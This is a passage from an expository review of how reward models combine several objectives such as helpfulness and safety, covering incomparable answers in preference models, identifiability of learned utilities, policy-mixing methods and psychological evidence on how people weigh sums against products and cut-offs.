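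4. "Better" and "worse" then share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Each must be less likely than "incomparable", so each has a probability above 1 − 2p, which is positive. By the reasoning in step 1, both probabilities are constant.
5. The probability of "equal" must then be constant too, and therefore zero everywhere, which contradicts step 2.

In the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model, only "incomparable" answers make the loss non-convex, but they also provide most of the information about conflict between objectives. Bianconi's thesis had already reported the non-convexity and proposed three earlier models, some of which dropped certain requirements to make optimisation easier.

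Drago and colleagues then bound the gap between the true and learned answer probabilities. For the best possible fit, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. If training instead stops at a local minimum, the bound gains a term proportional to how often the annotator says "incomparable", and more data does not reduce this term. The actual error may be smaller than the bound, but the theory does not guarantee that more comparisons will eliminate the error.

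With two objectives, the researchers can avoid this difficulty by splitting the search into a finite number of convex problems and taking the best solution. For a fixed number of features, the number of convex problems grows polynomially with the number of comparisons. They have no efficient equivalent for three or more objectives.

### What the four answers reveal

Drago and colleagues assume that each utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the comparisons vary enough to separate the features' effects. With 25 features, this takes at least 325 distinct feature differences. Under these assumptions, knowing the answer probabilities exactly is enough to determine the sum of the utilities, apart from an irrelevant constant, but not always the separate utilities.

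With two objectives, the answers leave open which is which and how strongly they conflict. Doubling the spread and halving γ gives the same probabilities, so the developer has to fix γ at some value. If the true utilities are h and s, the learned ones are

(h + s)/2 + c(h − s)/2 and (h + s)/2 − c(h − s)/2,

where c is the true γ divided by the developer's value. If the developer's value is correct, these are h and s. If it is twice the true value, they are 0.75h + 0.25s and 0.25h + 0.75s, so each learned objective is a blend. If it is half the true value, one of them is 1.5h − 0.5s, which rewards unsafe behaviour. For this reason, Drago and colleagues advise setting γ too high rather than too low.

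With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations of the utilities fit equally well. Suppose the true differences between two trajectories are (3, 0, 0). A rotation can turn them into (2, 2, −1), which has the same sum and spread, so all four answers keep their probabilities. But the first trajectory, which dominates the second under the true differences, is worse on the third objective after the rotation. The model therefore cannot always distinguish a clear improvement from a conflict between objectives.

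Drago and colleagues conjecture that four answers can satisfactorily identify only a limited number of objectives. Dubra and colleagues' uniqueness result suggests that the four answers are not the only cause of this limit, because error-free answers would distinguish (3, 0, 0) from (2, 2, −1). The rotations arise because the probabilities depend only on the sum and the spread. A score that also used the signs of the differences might reveal more.

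### Which policies remain safe to derive

If the objectives are weighted equally, the policy that maximises the sum of the learned utilities also maximises the sum of the true ones. For other weights, the guarantees depend on the developer not having set γ too low.

With two objectives, every policy that maximises a positively weighted sum of the learned utilities is on the true Pareto front. If γ is too high, the method misses policies near the ends of the front. For example, when c is one half, putting all the weight on the first learned objective is equivalent to weighting helpfulness and safety 75:25, so no choice of weights can favour helpfulness more than that.

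With three objectives, the guarantee holds near equal weights. Weights of two thirds, one sixth and one sixth lie on the boundary of the region where it holds. Outside that region, a policy may be off the front, but no other policy can beat it on every objective by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. With more than three objectives, the region around equal weights shrinks, and Drago and colleagues give no guarantee outside it.

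A policy on the Pareto front may still make the wrong trade-off. Suppose a developer gives learned safety a weight of 60% and two other learned objectives 20% each. Under one possible rotation of the objectives, the true weights are 47%, 47% and 7%, and the 7% could fall on safety. No other policy does better on every objective than the resulting policy, but it isn't the one the developer intended.

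Drago and colleagues illustrated the theory on a five-by-five grid. The agent had up to three objectives: reach a target in the bottom-right corner, reach the top row, and stay away from cells next to obstacles. A program answered 5,000 comparisons using the four-answer model itself, and they repeated the test ten times. With two objectives, they recovered the target reward almost exactly and also recovered the row-by-row pattern of the top-row reward. With three, both of the other learned rewards included part of the obstacle penalty, and the learned top-row reward was positive at the target.

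This is what the theory predicts, but the test was easy. The researchers fixed γ at its true value and matched the learned objectives to the true ones afterwards, both of which required knowing the answers. They did not test human annotators or a program that followed a different model.

The method also doesn't recover a product rule. It assumes utilities that are linear in known features, and the policy guarantees cover only weighted sums. Multiplying the learned utilities can favor the wrong response. If c is one half, a response with true scores of (10, 0) has learned scores of (7.5, 2.5), whose product is 18.75. A balanced response with true scores of (4, 4) keeps those scores, whose product is 16, so the rule would prefer the completely unsafe response.

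### Keeping several rewards or policies

Other researchers avoid a single merged reward without asking annotators for a new kind of answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, address this by treating every comparison as an objective, which a reward function passes if it ranks the two options as the annotator did. They argue that, without noise, the best policy for each group of like-minded annotators is Pareto-optimal across all the comparisons.

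Their algorithm starts with many random reward functions and shuffles the comparisons. It keeps only the functions that pass the first comparison, then those that also pass the next, and skips any comparison that none of the remaining functions passes. It repeats the selection with new random orders, adds noise to the chosen functions and starts again. Since different comparisons come first each time, annotators who contradict each other can end up with different reward functions. The selected functions are Pareto-optimal only relative to the candidates available at the time.

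Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested the method on a reward model based on Llama 2 7B, using helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that were not labeled by objective. Averaging the scores of all the learned functions gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6%, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model, but accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.1%. Using the tenth percentile of the scores instead of the average lowered the jailbreak rate to 15.0%, with 65.7% accuracy. A version of distributional preference learning did slightly better than either, with a 13.4% jailbreak rate and 66.2% accuracy. These tests support keeping several reward functions during learning, but the researchers still merged the scores at the end.

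Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, postpone merging until the language model writes its answer. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and a negative policy that favours responses that fail on any reward. All the policies share one language model. To choose each token (a word or part of a word), PRISM combines the policies' raw scores z:

z = a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ − b · z₋, with a₁ + … + aₙ − b = 1.

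Here z₋ is the negative policy's score. Liang and colleagues derive this formula by maximising a weighted sum of the rewards minus a penalty for failing on any of them, so in theory the mixture still optimises a merged reward. The benefits are that the rewards compete less during training and users can change the weights a and b without retraining.

Liang and colleagues report that PRISM beat the best merged-reward method by 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points on three small language models, which were tested on science questions with rewards for accuracy and format. The 8.0-point lead shrinks to 2.6 if PRISM's average is calculated in the same way as the other methods'. Among the merged-reward methods, multiplying the rewards did better than adding them on one model and worse on the other two, so the advantage Gao and colleagues found for non-linear rewards in drug design did not carry over consistently.

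### How an agent can act on an incomplete ranking

Critics object that a chatbot has to send one response even if nobody can rank the candidates. Defenders reply that a rational agent needs only an option that no available alternative beats. Drago and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen for this position. This standard rules out D when C is available and permits either A or C.

An agent can always find an unbeaten option by maximising what Dubra and colleagues call an Aumann utility, a function whose average is higher for the better option whenever the person has a strict preference, and equal for both options whenever the person is indifferent. Such a function exists under their conditions, but it also ranks pairs that the person declined to rank, so nobody can tell from the function alone which pairs those were. Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness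 Axiom*, withdrew one of his original theorems as stated, but showed that it holds when finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as they do with a fixed list of objectives. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, identifies preferences for which suitable choices can be found by optimisation with adjustable parameters.

A stronger objection is that an agent without a single score to maximize can make a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. It may swap A = (9, 1) for C = (6, 3), since C is not worse, and then swap C for (8, 1), which is not worse than C. It ends up with less helpfulness than it started with and no more safety. The agent can avoid this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing anything worse than one of them. Critics answer that such an agent might as well have followed one utility function from the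 start. Defenders accept that its choices may look the same, but deny that the annotators preferred that function to the others that fit their answers.

This defence convincingly describes what annotators prefer, but it is less helpful to a developer who needs a default policy. If several policies are unbeaten, the developer can show users what each one does and let them choose. But an agent that works alone on a long task can't keep stopping to ask, so somebody has to give it a rule in advance for choosing between incomparable options.

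## Evidence on how people combine objectives

The case for a weighted sum depends most directly on how people combine objectives. If labellers add objectives together, separate scores and a few weights can capture their trade-offs. If they multiply them or use cut-offs, the fitted weights may fail on outcomes unlike those the labellers compared. Those who want to limit how far a gain on one objective can offset a loss on another need evidence that people want such limits, unless they would impose them regardless of what people want. A single learned score can represent any rule that people apply consistently within one response. The view that objectives should not be merged depends mainly on whether people can rank every pair of options.

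### Compensatory and non-compensatory judgement

Psychologists call a judgement compensatory if strength on one objective can make up for weakness on another, and non-compensatory if it can't. A weighted sum is compensatory. Multiplying scores is non-linear but still largely compensatory, since (2, 8) and (4, 4) both have a product of 16. The exception is a score of zero, which makes the product zero whatever the other scores are.

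Cut-offs and priority orders are the main non-compensatory rules. A conjunctive rule accepts an option only if it meets the cut-off on every objective, while a disjunctive rule accepts it if it meets at least one. People who use a priority order often ignore small differences, and this version of the rule is called the lexicographic semiorder. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) defines it as a rule in which a difference on an objective decides the choice only if it exceeds a just-noticeable amount, and the person guesses if no difference is large enough.

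This small change to strict priority can make preferences cyclic. Suppose three responses have helpfulness and safety scores, in that order, of A = (9, 1), B = (4, 4) and C = (6, 3). A labeller chooses the safer response unless the safety scores differ by two points or less, in which case they choose the more helpful one. The labeller prefers A to C, because their safety scores differ by two points, and C to B, because theirs differ by one. But B is three points safer than A, so the labeller prefers B to A. No single score for each response can reproduce these choices, whether it comes from a sum, a product or a neural network.

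### Early tests of non-linear rules

In 1970 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn tested whether non-compensatory rules describe people's decisions better than weighted sums do. He approximated the conjunctive and disjunctive rules with smooth functions so that he could fit them to data, and both fitted some decisions better than the linear model. For the conjunctive rule, researchers take logarithms of the scores and of the person's rating y before fitting the weights:

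log y = b₀ + b₁ log x₁ + … + bₙ log xₙ.

The conjunctive model is a product rule with an exponent on each objective, so it has no sharp cut-offs despite its name. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) reports that Einhorn showed this model was more appropriate when accepting a bad option had serious consequences. The same reasoning could apply to an unsafe answer from a chatbot.

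Ogilvie followed this up with two experiments. Participants saw six numerical scores for each of 40 graduates applying for a job, and rated how well each would perform. Some participants saw labels such as "dependability" and "intelligence" on the scores. Some received instructions that stressed the consequences of a bad decision. The linear model described the ratings better overall. In the first experiment, the conjunctive model did as well as the linear one when the stated consequences were serious, as Einhorn's account would suggest. In the second, it did as well when the scores had labels and the stated consequences were minor, which doesn't fit that account. Ogilvie suggested that revised instructions had made participants in the second experiment more involved in the task.

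A third kind of model, which added interactions chosen separately for each person, fit most participants best. But the interactions followed no common pattern, and extra terms chosen to suit the data usually improve the fit to that data. The correlations for the first two models also aren't directly comparable. One model predicts ratings and the other predicts their logarithms, which spread low ratings further apart, so the correlations measure different errors. Together, these studies make it plausible that some people don't simply add objectives in some tasks, but they don't establish when.

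### Why weighted sums predict so well

Dawes and Corrigan (1974), in *Linear models in decision making*, reviewed the contexts in which weighted sums had succeeded. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, had already explained why a sum can predict well even when the true process is not additive. His most striking example is a laboratory task in which experimenters gave each drawn ellipse a value of

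ij + jk + ik,

where i, j and k stood for its size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is an interaction, yet the plain sum of the three features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value. The participants, who learned the true value after each guess, managed only 0.84.

Some algebra shows how this happens. Let two scores x and y each have an average of m, and write each score as m plus a deviation, dx or dy. Their product is then

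xy = m² + m·dx + m·dy + dx·dy.

Only the last term is an interaction, and it is small when the deviations are small compared with m. Over all 100 pairs of whole-number scores from 1 to 10, the best weighted sum accounts for 88% of the variance in the product, and the best one for the minimum accounts for 75%. The errors are large when one score is high and the other is low. For example, the product of 10 and 1 is 10, but the best-fitting sum predicts about 30, the same as for a response that is average on both objectives.

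Dawes gives three reasons for the success of weighted sums:

1. In most tasks that researchers study, a higher score on one objective makes the outcome better whatever the other scores are. Sums approximate such relationships well.
2. Random error in the judgements shrinks all the fitted weights by the same factor on average, so their proportions survive.
3. Error in measuring the objectives makes the best prediction rule more linear, even if the true rule consists of cut-offs.

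The third reason is measurement error. Suppose an outcome is acceptable only if its true helpfulness and safety both pass a cut-off, but we observe each score with some error. If observed helpfulness is far above its cut-off, we can be confident that true helpfulness passes, so an observed safety score exactly at its cut-off gives an even chance of passing both. If the two observed scores are equally close to their cut-offs, each must be about half a standard error above its cut-off to give the same chance. The best prediction therefore lets a higher observed score on one objective make up for a lower one on the other, although the true rule does not. As the error grows, the sharp corner in the predicted boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes flattens towards a straight line.

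The exact weights often matter little too. Dawes describes a study in which 80 students predicted the grades of 90 first-year psychology students from ten scores each. The students' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Linear models fitted to each student's predictions reached 0.50, models with random weights of the right sign averaged 0.51, and equal weights reached 0.60. Dawes had earlier believed that a linear model of an expert works by distilling the expert's knowledge. The result for random weights made him doubt this, because those models contained no expertise beyond the choice of variables and the direction of each effect.

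A model can therefore predict judgements well without describing how people make them. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, called such a model "paramorphic". The problem also affects models with interactions. Kohli and Jedidi (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, point out that a logistic regression can represent the same cut-off rule using only the separate effects of each criterion or only their interactions. Suppose x and y are each 1 if an option passes a test and 0 if it fails, and a person accepts only options that pass both. The models

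σ(10x + 10y − 15) and σ(10xy − 5)

both give options that pass the two tests a 99% chance of acceptance and all others less than 1%. Someone who reads the first as evidence of adding and the second as evidence of multiplying would draw opposite conclusions from the same behaviour.

### How people choose between kidney patients

Interviews offer evidence about how people reach their choices, which choice data alone can't provide. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients and explained their choices. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. Fairness matters when choosing between people in a way that it doesn't when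 comparing two chatbot answers. Still, each participant had to combine several features into one judgement, which is formally the same task as combining helpfulness and safety.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear transformations. Some considered whether a patient had dependents but saw no important difference between one and two. Others thought waiting time mattered only after about five years, when the risk of dying on dialysis rises. One participant compared years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close, a rule known as a lexicographic semiorder. Two said a patient's children should count only if the children or the patient were young, so the value of one feature depended on another. In difficult cases, some participants gave points for each advantage and compared the totals.

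These accounts conflict with a weighted sum of the raw features, but some are consistent with a sum of transformed features. For example, someone might give one point for having any dependents and another for a long wait, then add the points. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence for curvature in individual features than for interactions between them. Many of the thresholds also limit the value of having more of something good, as the log-sigmoid reward of Wang and colleagues does above its reference point. Unlike a safety veto, they still allow a strong advantage on one feature to make up for a failure on another.

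Self-reports also have limits. Many participants said that assigning weights to features best described their approach, but none could give precise weights, and several confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered. Six said they were unsure about their decisions, in some cases because they wanted more information about the patients. This is different from fully understanding both options and still refusing to rank them.

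Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tested similar ideas on two existing sets of kidney allocation decisions, from 15 and 40 participants. They fitted a separate model to each person, training it on 70% of that person's choices and testing it on the rest. The model passes each patient feature through a learned curve, which can be a threshold and can change with the value of one other feature. It then adds the results for each patient and converts the difference between two patients' totals into the probability of choosing one over the other.

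| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw features | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Learned curves, Bradley–Terry noise | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The simulated participants followed programmed rules, including thresholds, diminishing returns and points tallies, so a weighted sum of the raw features was the wrong model for them. It still lost only four percentage points of accuracy. The near-tie for real participants is therefore weak evidence that they use a weighted sum, and Dawes's argument would lead us to expect a near-tie even if they did not.

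The learned curves still showed patterns that the weighted sum missed. For one participant, years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and the step from no dependents to one mattered much more than the step from one to two. The curves are a plausible account of this person's reasoning, but the choices are only weak evidence for them over plain weights, because accuracy was 78% with the curves and 76% without them, and results varied by four or five points between random splits of the data.

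Researchers still fit weighted sums to moral choices. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), for example, fits one to each person's comparisons in five datasets, including kidney allocation. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict similar choices. To find out whether labellers combine helpfulness and safety by adding them, a developer would need to repeat the test of Cousins and colleagues on chatbot answers, with separate scores for the two objectives. The test would also need enough answers that score high on one objective and low on the other for the rules to predict different choices.

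### Sums and products in compromises between groups

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) used options on which the sum and the product disagree. American participants imagined that a local health department wanted opinions on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". In one example, a proposal would save the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another would save each group $51. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

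In the main set of problems where the rules favoured different proposals, participants who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the highest product in 116 of 216 responses and the one with the highest sum in 37. Both counts differ clearly from the 72 expected from guessing. Other participants also saw charts that showed each proposal's sum as an area, its product as a volume, or both. In each of these conditions, participants chose the proposal with the highest product in 145 to 165 of 216 responses, even when the only chart they saw showed sums.

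People found the numbers confusing without charts. When both rules favoured the same proposal, participants without charts chose it in 56 of 132 responses, compared with 85 to 100 for participants with charts. The product also outperformed the worst-case rule and a sum with a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty. Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the highest total to the best outcome for the worst-off person. These results are the clearest evidence that people's judgements can favour a non-linear rule, and they support partial compensation more than a rule that counts only the lowest score.

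The result concerns compromises between groups. A participant may reject the proposal worth $1, $101 and $101 because it neglects one group, whereas no one is left out when an answer is helpful but badly organised. Moore and colleagues note that the same formulas could describe conflicts within one person, such as wanting a burger while worrying about animal welfare, but the assumptions behind them may not hold there. The product also depends on what counts as zero. If each group already had $100 of savings and we multiplied total savings instead of new ones, the $1, $101 and $101 proposal would have the higher product. Participants could treat "no change" as a natural zero, but helpfulness has no obvious zero.

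Moore and colleagues also checked how often the two rules disagree in existing data. The rules disagreed in 1.5% of cases in a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas, 1% in a dataset of opinions from different groups and 0.7% in a dataset about accidents with self-driving cars, compared with 17% of problems with random outcomes between 1 and 101. A model that adds could therefore predict nearly every choice in the existing datasets, even if everyone multiplied.

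### Why some comparisons are harder than others

Researchers who infer a rule from choices also need a model of people's mistakes. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing the better option depends only on the difference in overall value. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that it also depends on how much the person has to weigh advantages against disadvantages. A phone plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 and $4.45, because the monthly fees are almost equal. A plan at $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte is much harder to compare with the $10.95 plan, because one has a much cheaper monthly fee and the other has much cheaper data.

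Their model assumes that people value options by a weighted sum, U(x) = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ. The ease of comparing x and y depends on the ratio

R = |U(x) − U(y)| / (|β₁(x₁ − y₁)| + … + |βₙ(xₙ − yₙ)|).

R is the overall difference in value between two options, divided by the sum of the absolute differences in value on each objective. It is 1 if one option Pareto-dominates the other and 0 if the advantages and disadvantages balance exactly. With Shubatt and Yang's simulation settings, the chance of choosing the better option is 1 − ½√(1 − R).

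We can apply this to the earlier responses and to D = (5, 2), assuming that a labeller gives both objectives a weight of one:

| Pair, better response first | Difference in value | R | Bradley–Terry | Comparison complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 2 | 1 | 88% | 100% |
| A and B | 2 | 0.25 | 88% | 57% |
| C and B | 1 | 0.33 | 73% | 59% |
| A and C | 1 | 0.2 | 73% | 55% |

The difference in value is the same within each of the first two pairs, but the labeller should almost never make a mistake on one pair and should be close to guessing on the other.

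Shubatt and Yang tested this with 662 choices between phone plans that had two to four kinds of cost. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and earned more if they picked the cheaper plan, so adding up the costs was the correct rule. Each participant made 50 choices, including ten repeats. People contradicted their earlier choice about 5% of the time when one plan was close to being better in every respect, and more than four times as often when R was lowest. They also made more errors, took longer and felt less certain when R was low. All these patterns remained after the researchers controlled for the difference in total cost.

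The model explained 36% of the variation in choice rates across problems, compared with 34% for the best of three alternatives from behavioural economics. Combining the two explained 42%, so difficult trade-offs were not the only influence. Still, the experiment shows that people can depart from the Bradley–Terry pattern even when the right answer is a sum, so such departures alone are not evidence that people multiply objectives or use cut-offs.

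In this model, difficulty in choosing between two options makes people less consistent but does not favour either option. Adding a third option can favour one of them. Suppose a labeller finds A and C hard to compare and then also sees D, which is worse than C on both objectives but not worse than A on both. The easy comparison between C and D makes C look good and can shift choices from A to C. Experiments on consumer choice have often found this "decoy effect". It could affect reward models trained on rankings of several answers, such as the rankings Ouyang and colleagues collected, because a labeller's apparent trade-off between A and C would depend on which other answers were shown.

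### Rules that change with the context

People may not use a fixed rule to combine objectives. In the kidney interviews, participants decided quickly when every feature they cared about favoured one patient. In harder cases, they first dropped the features that seemed unimportant, then either counted points or relied on the most important feature. One participant who normally counted points used the most important feature to settle a tie. A study with mostly easy pairs and a study with mostly hard ones could therefore find different rules in the same people.

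If the rule people use to combine objectives changes only with the question, a single learned score can represent it, because the score takes the question as an input. Fixed weights cannot represent such a change, but a developer could fit different weights for different kinds of question.

Both views have more difficulty with weights that change depending on the pair. One participant in the kidney study gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were otherwise similar. Another ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it seemed small next to the difference in years of life. A reward model scores each response separately, so it can't adjust its weights to the pair and has to average over the pairs in its training data. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a formal model of choice to argue that forced comparisons between similar options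 can miss important parts of what people value. If that is right, more comparisons of the same kind would make the average more precise without showing which rule people would endorse after seeing the full range of options.

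## What comparisons can reveal about the combination rule

Even if every labeller used one rule for every pair, their comparisons might not show which rule it was. A sum and a product rank most pairs of responses the same way, and some rules that look different rank every pair the same way.

Whole-number scores from 1 to 3 on two objectives allow nine different responses, which form 36 pairs. An equal-weight sum and a product disagree on only two of these pairs, (2, 2) against (1, 3) and (2, 2) against (3, 1). In both, the sums are equal, but (2, 2) has the higher product, 4 against 3. The two rules first rank a pair in opposite orders on a scale from 1 to 5, where (1, 5) has a higher sum than (2, 3), 6 against 5, but a lower product, 5 against 6. This reversal and its mirror images make up only four of the 300 pairs on that scale.

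A model that adds the scores and picks at random when they tie would therefore predict about 97% of the choices of someone who multiplies on the three-point scale. Noise makes the difference even harder to detect. If a labeller's Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of the product, they choose (2, 2) over (1, 3) 57% of the time. Distinguishing 57% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 200 answers to that question. Only one random pair in 18 is informative in this way, so a developer who drew pairs at random and looked only at which response won more often would need about 3,600 comparisons.

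### When a product is also a sum

Choosing better pairs helps to separate a product from a sum of the raw scores. It doesn't help if the sum can use curved scores. For positive scores,

log(xy) = log x + log y,

and taking logarithms never changes which of two numbers is larger. A model that adds a free curve for helpfulness to a free curve for safety can therefore reproduce every noiseless choice of someone who multiplies. Taking logarithms turns Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative form into a sum in the same way, so comparisons between definite outcomes can't show whether its interaction term is zero.

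Such comparisons can still reveal the shape of the curves. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène et al., 2026) restates the standard result that preferences fix the curves of an additive model apart from their zero points and unit. If the scores have trustworthy units, a developer could learn that each extra point of safety matters less than the last, and so rule out a sum of raw scores. But the developer could not tell whether the person adds logarithms or multiplies.

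A score of exactly zero can distinguish multiplication from addition. Someone who multiplies is indifferent between (0, 3) and (0, 7) but prefers (1, 7) to (1, 3). No additive model fits both judgements, because the first requires the safety curve to give 3 and 7 the same value and the second requires it to give them different values. A developer could therefore ask people which of two completely useless responses is better when the two differ in safety. This test only works if a score of zero means "completely useless", which isn't usually true of learned scores.

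### When nobody observes the separate scores

So far we have assumed that the developer knows x and y. If only the overall choices are available, the two factors of a product are not unique, because

xy = (xh) · (y/h)

for any positive h, and h can differ from one response to another. Take the earlier responses A = (9, 1), B = (4, 4) and C = (6, 3), with helpfulness first and safety second. If h is 1/3 for A and 2 for the other two, the factors become (3, 3), (8, 2) and (12, 1.5). The products are still 9, 16 and 18, so a model with these factors predicts exactly the same choices. But A, the least safe of the three, now has the highest "safety" score. A developer who set a minimum on that score would approve the wrong response.

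Labellers can judge helpfulness and safety separately, which removes this freedom, but the separate Bradley–Terry scores still have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every safety score gives A = (9, 11), B = (4, 14) and C = (6, 13). The products become 99, 56 and 78, so A wins instead of C. More safety comparisons of the same kind cannot show which set of safety scores is right.

This problem is worse with chatbot data, because labellers normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. A product rule could favour helpfulness on one prompt and safety on the next just because the network set the zeros differently. Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid reward uses reference responses to set the zero, but the developer has to choose them.

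The unit of a Bradley–Terry score is also a problem, because it depends on how consistent the labellers are, and more consistent labellers produce larger gaps. Suppose the safety labellers become consistent enough to double every safety score, without changing their opinions about safety. The scores are now (9, 2), (4, 8) and (6, 6). The product still ranks C first, but the winner under the minimum rule changes from B to C.

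### When annotators follow different rules

Pooling answers from several people can hide the rules they use. Suppose that half the annotators add the scores, half use the lowest score, and nobody makes mistakes. The first group ranks A above C above B, and the second ranks B above C above A. Every pair then splits 50:50, so the fitted model gives all three responses the same score, although no annotator thinks they are equally good. Now suppose we add a third group of the same size who multiply the scores and rank C above B above A. Two thirds of all annotators agree with this ranking on each pair, so it becomes the majority ranking even though only a third of them multiply.

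Recording who gave each answer lets a developer fit a separate rule to each person. Auriau and colleagues show that when two people both answer each question, a developer can sometimes recover their two rules without knowing who gave which answer. In one of their examples, an electric car costs €30,000 and has a range of 200 km. Each person gives the price that would make a car with a range of 400 km equally attractive, and the answers are €34,000 and €43,000.

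Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite number of questions can completely identify two people's rules when each rule is a sum of curves made of straight segments with known breakpoints. From a question that stays within one segment of each curve, we can learn the two people's exchange rates there, but not which person each rate belongs to. Questions that cross into a neighbouring segment link the rates already found to those in the new segment. The proof assumes exact answers and purely additive rules. Ordinary preference data is far less informative, because it usually contains one noisy choice per pair from one of many annotators.

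### Questions about gambles

Choices between gambles can distinguish a product from its logarithm because they depend on how far apart the values of outcomes are. The two coin flips used earlier to test Pareto indifference also work here, with scores from 1 to 10. The first gives (10, 10) or (1, 1), and the second gives (10, 1) or (1, 10). Anyone whose utility adds up a function of each score is indifferent between them, whatever the functions are. Someone who maximises the average product prefers the first, where it is 50.5, to the second, where it is 10. A strict preference for either lottery therefore rules out every additive utility, which no comparison between certain outcomes with positive scores could do in this case.

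The answer depends on the person's attitude to risk as well as on how the objectives interact. Someone whose utility is −1/(xy) ranks definite outcomes in the same order as someone whose utility is xy, but prefers the second lottery because the outcome (1, 1) is so bad for them. Comparing definite outcomes can show that utility is some increasing function g of xy, but finding g requires comparisons between gambles.

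One standard method is to ask people to choose between a definite outcome and a gamble between the best and worst ones. With g scaled to 0 at (1, 1) and 1 at (10, 10), response B, which has a product of 16, is worth 0.15 if utility is the product itself and 0.60 if it is the logarithm of the product. A person whose utility is the product would therefore choose a gamble with a 40% chance of (10, 10) and a 60% chance of (1, 1) over B, while a person whose utility is the logarithm would choose B.

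Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, extend this idea to tracing a whole utility curve. They approximate the curve by straight segments and treat the rise over each segment as an unknown. They first choose how to divide the remaining possibilities, then construct a pair of lotteries that makes exactly that division. Each round of questions shrinks the remaining uncertainty about the segmented curve by at least a constant factor. This guarantee assumes that people never make mistakes, which is a strong assumption for questions about gambles.

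### Sums over time

Comparisons between clips with several steps can reveal some of what comparisons between gambles reveal, because they require people to add rewards. For example, the product of the objectives and the logarithm of that product rank single steps in the same order, but they can rank longer clips differently. Suppose the products are 16 and 16 for the two steps of one clip, and 36 and 4 for the two steps of another. If the reward at each step is the product, the second clip wins by 40 to 32. If the reward is the logarithm of the product, the first clip wins, because 16 × 16 = 256 is more than 36 × 4 = 144.

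This inference depends on people judging a clip by its summed reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the decisions in it instead. The regret of a clip c is

regret(c) = sum over its steps of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a),

where V\*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The chance of preferring clip 1 is σ(regret(c₂) − regret(c₁)), so lower regret is better.

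Suppose that an agent loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps directly away from it both have a summed reward of −2. The first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. If people judge by regret, the earlier test of products against logarithms can fail, because both clips in that test may contain the best actions available in their situations. People should then split evenly between the clips under either reward.

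Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Choices based on summed reward don't always do so, and they give three cases:

1. If people make no errors, their choices reveal only the order of the sums.
2. If runs can have different lengths but people compare only clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no answer. It can change whether the agent prefers to finish quickly or carry on.
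3. If every clip has only one step, the answers contain no information about how heavily people discount later rewards.

In a grid world, regret also predicted real people's choices better than summed reward did, and rewards learned with the regret model led to policies that matched people's interests better. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action, which may be unrealistic when they judge an agent's work in an unfamiliar field. For a single chatbot response, the two models make the same predictions, because both responses start from the same prompt and end the task.

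### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward cannot be detected even with unlimited data. It assumes that people judge by the discounted sum of rewards and that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

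One invisible change is potential shaping, which replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of a task. Without discounting, this is like paying an agent five points for entering a room and taking them back when it leaves. The extra terms cancel along the way, so two runs keep the same difference in return if Φ has the same value at every starting state.

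| Kind of data | Changes to the reward that remain invisible |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with equal values at the start; rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
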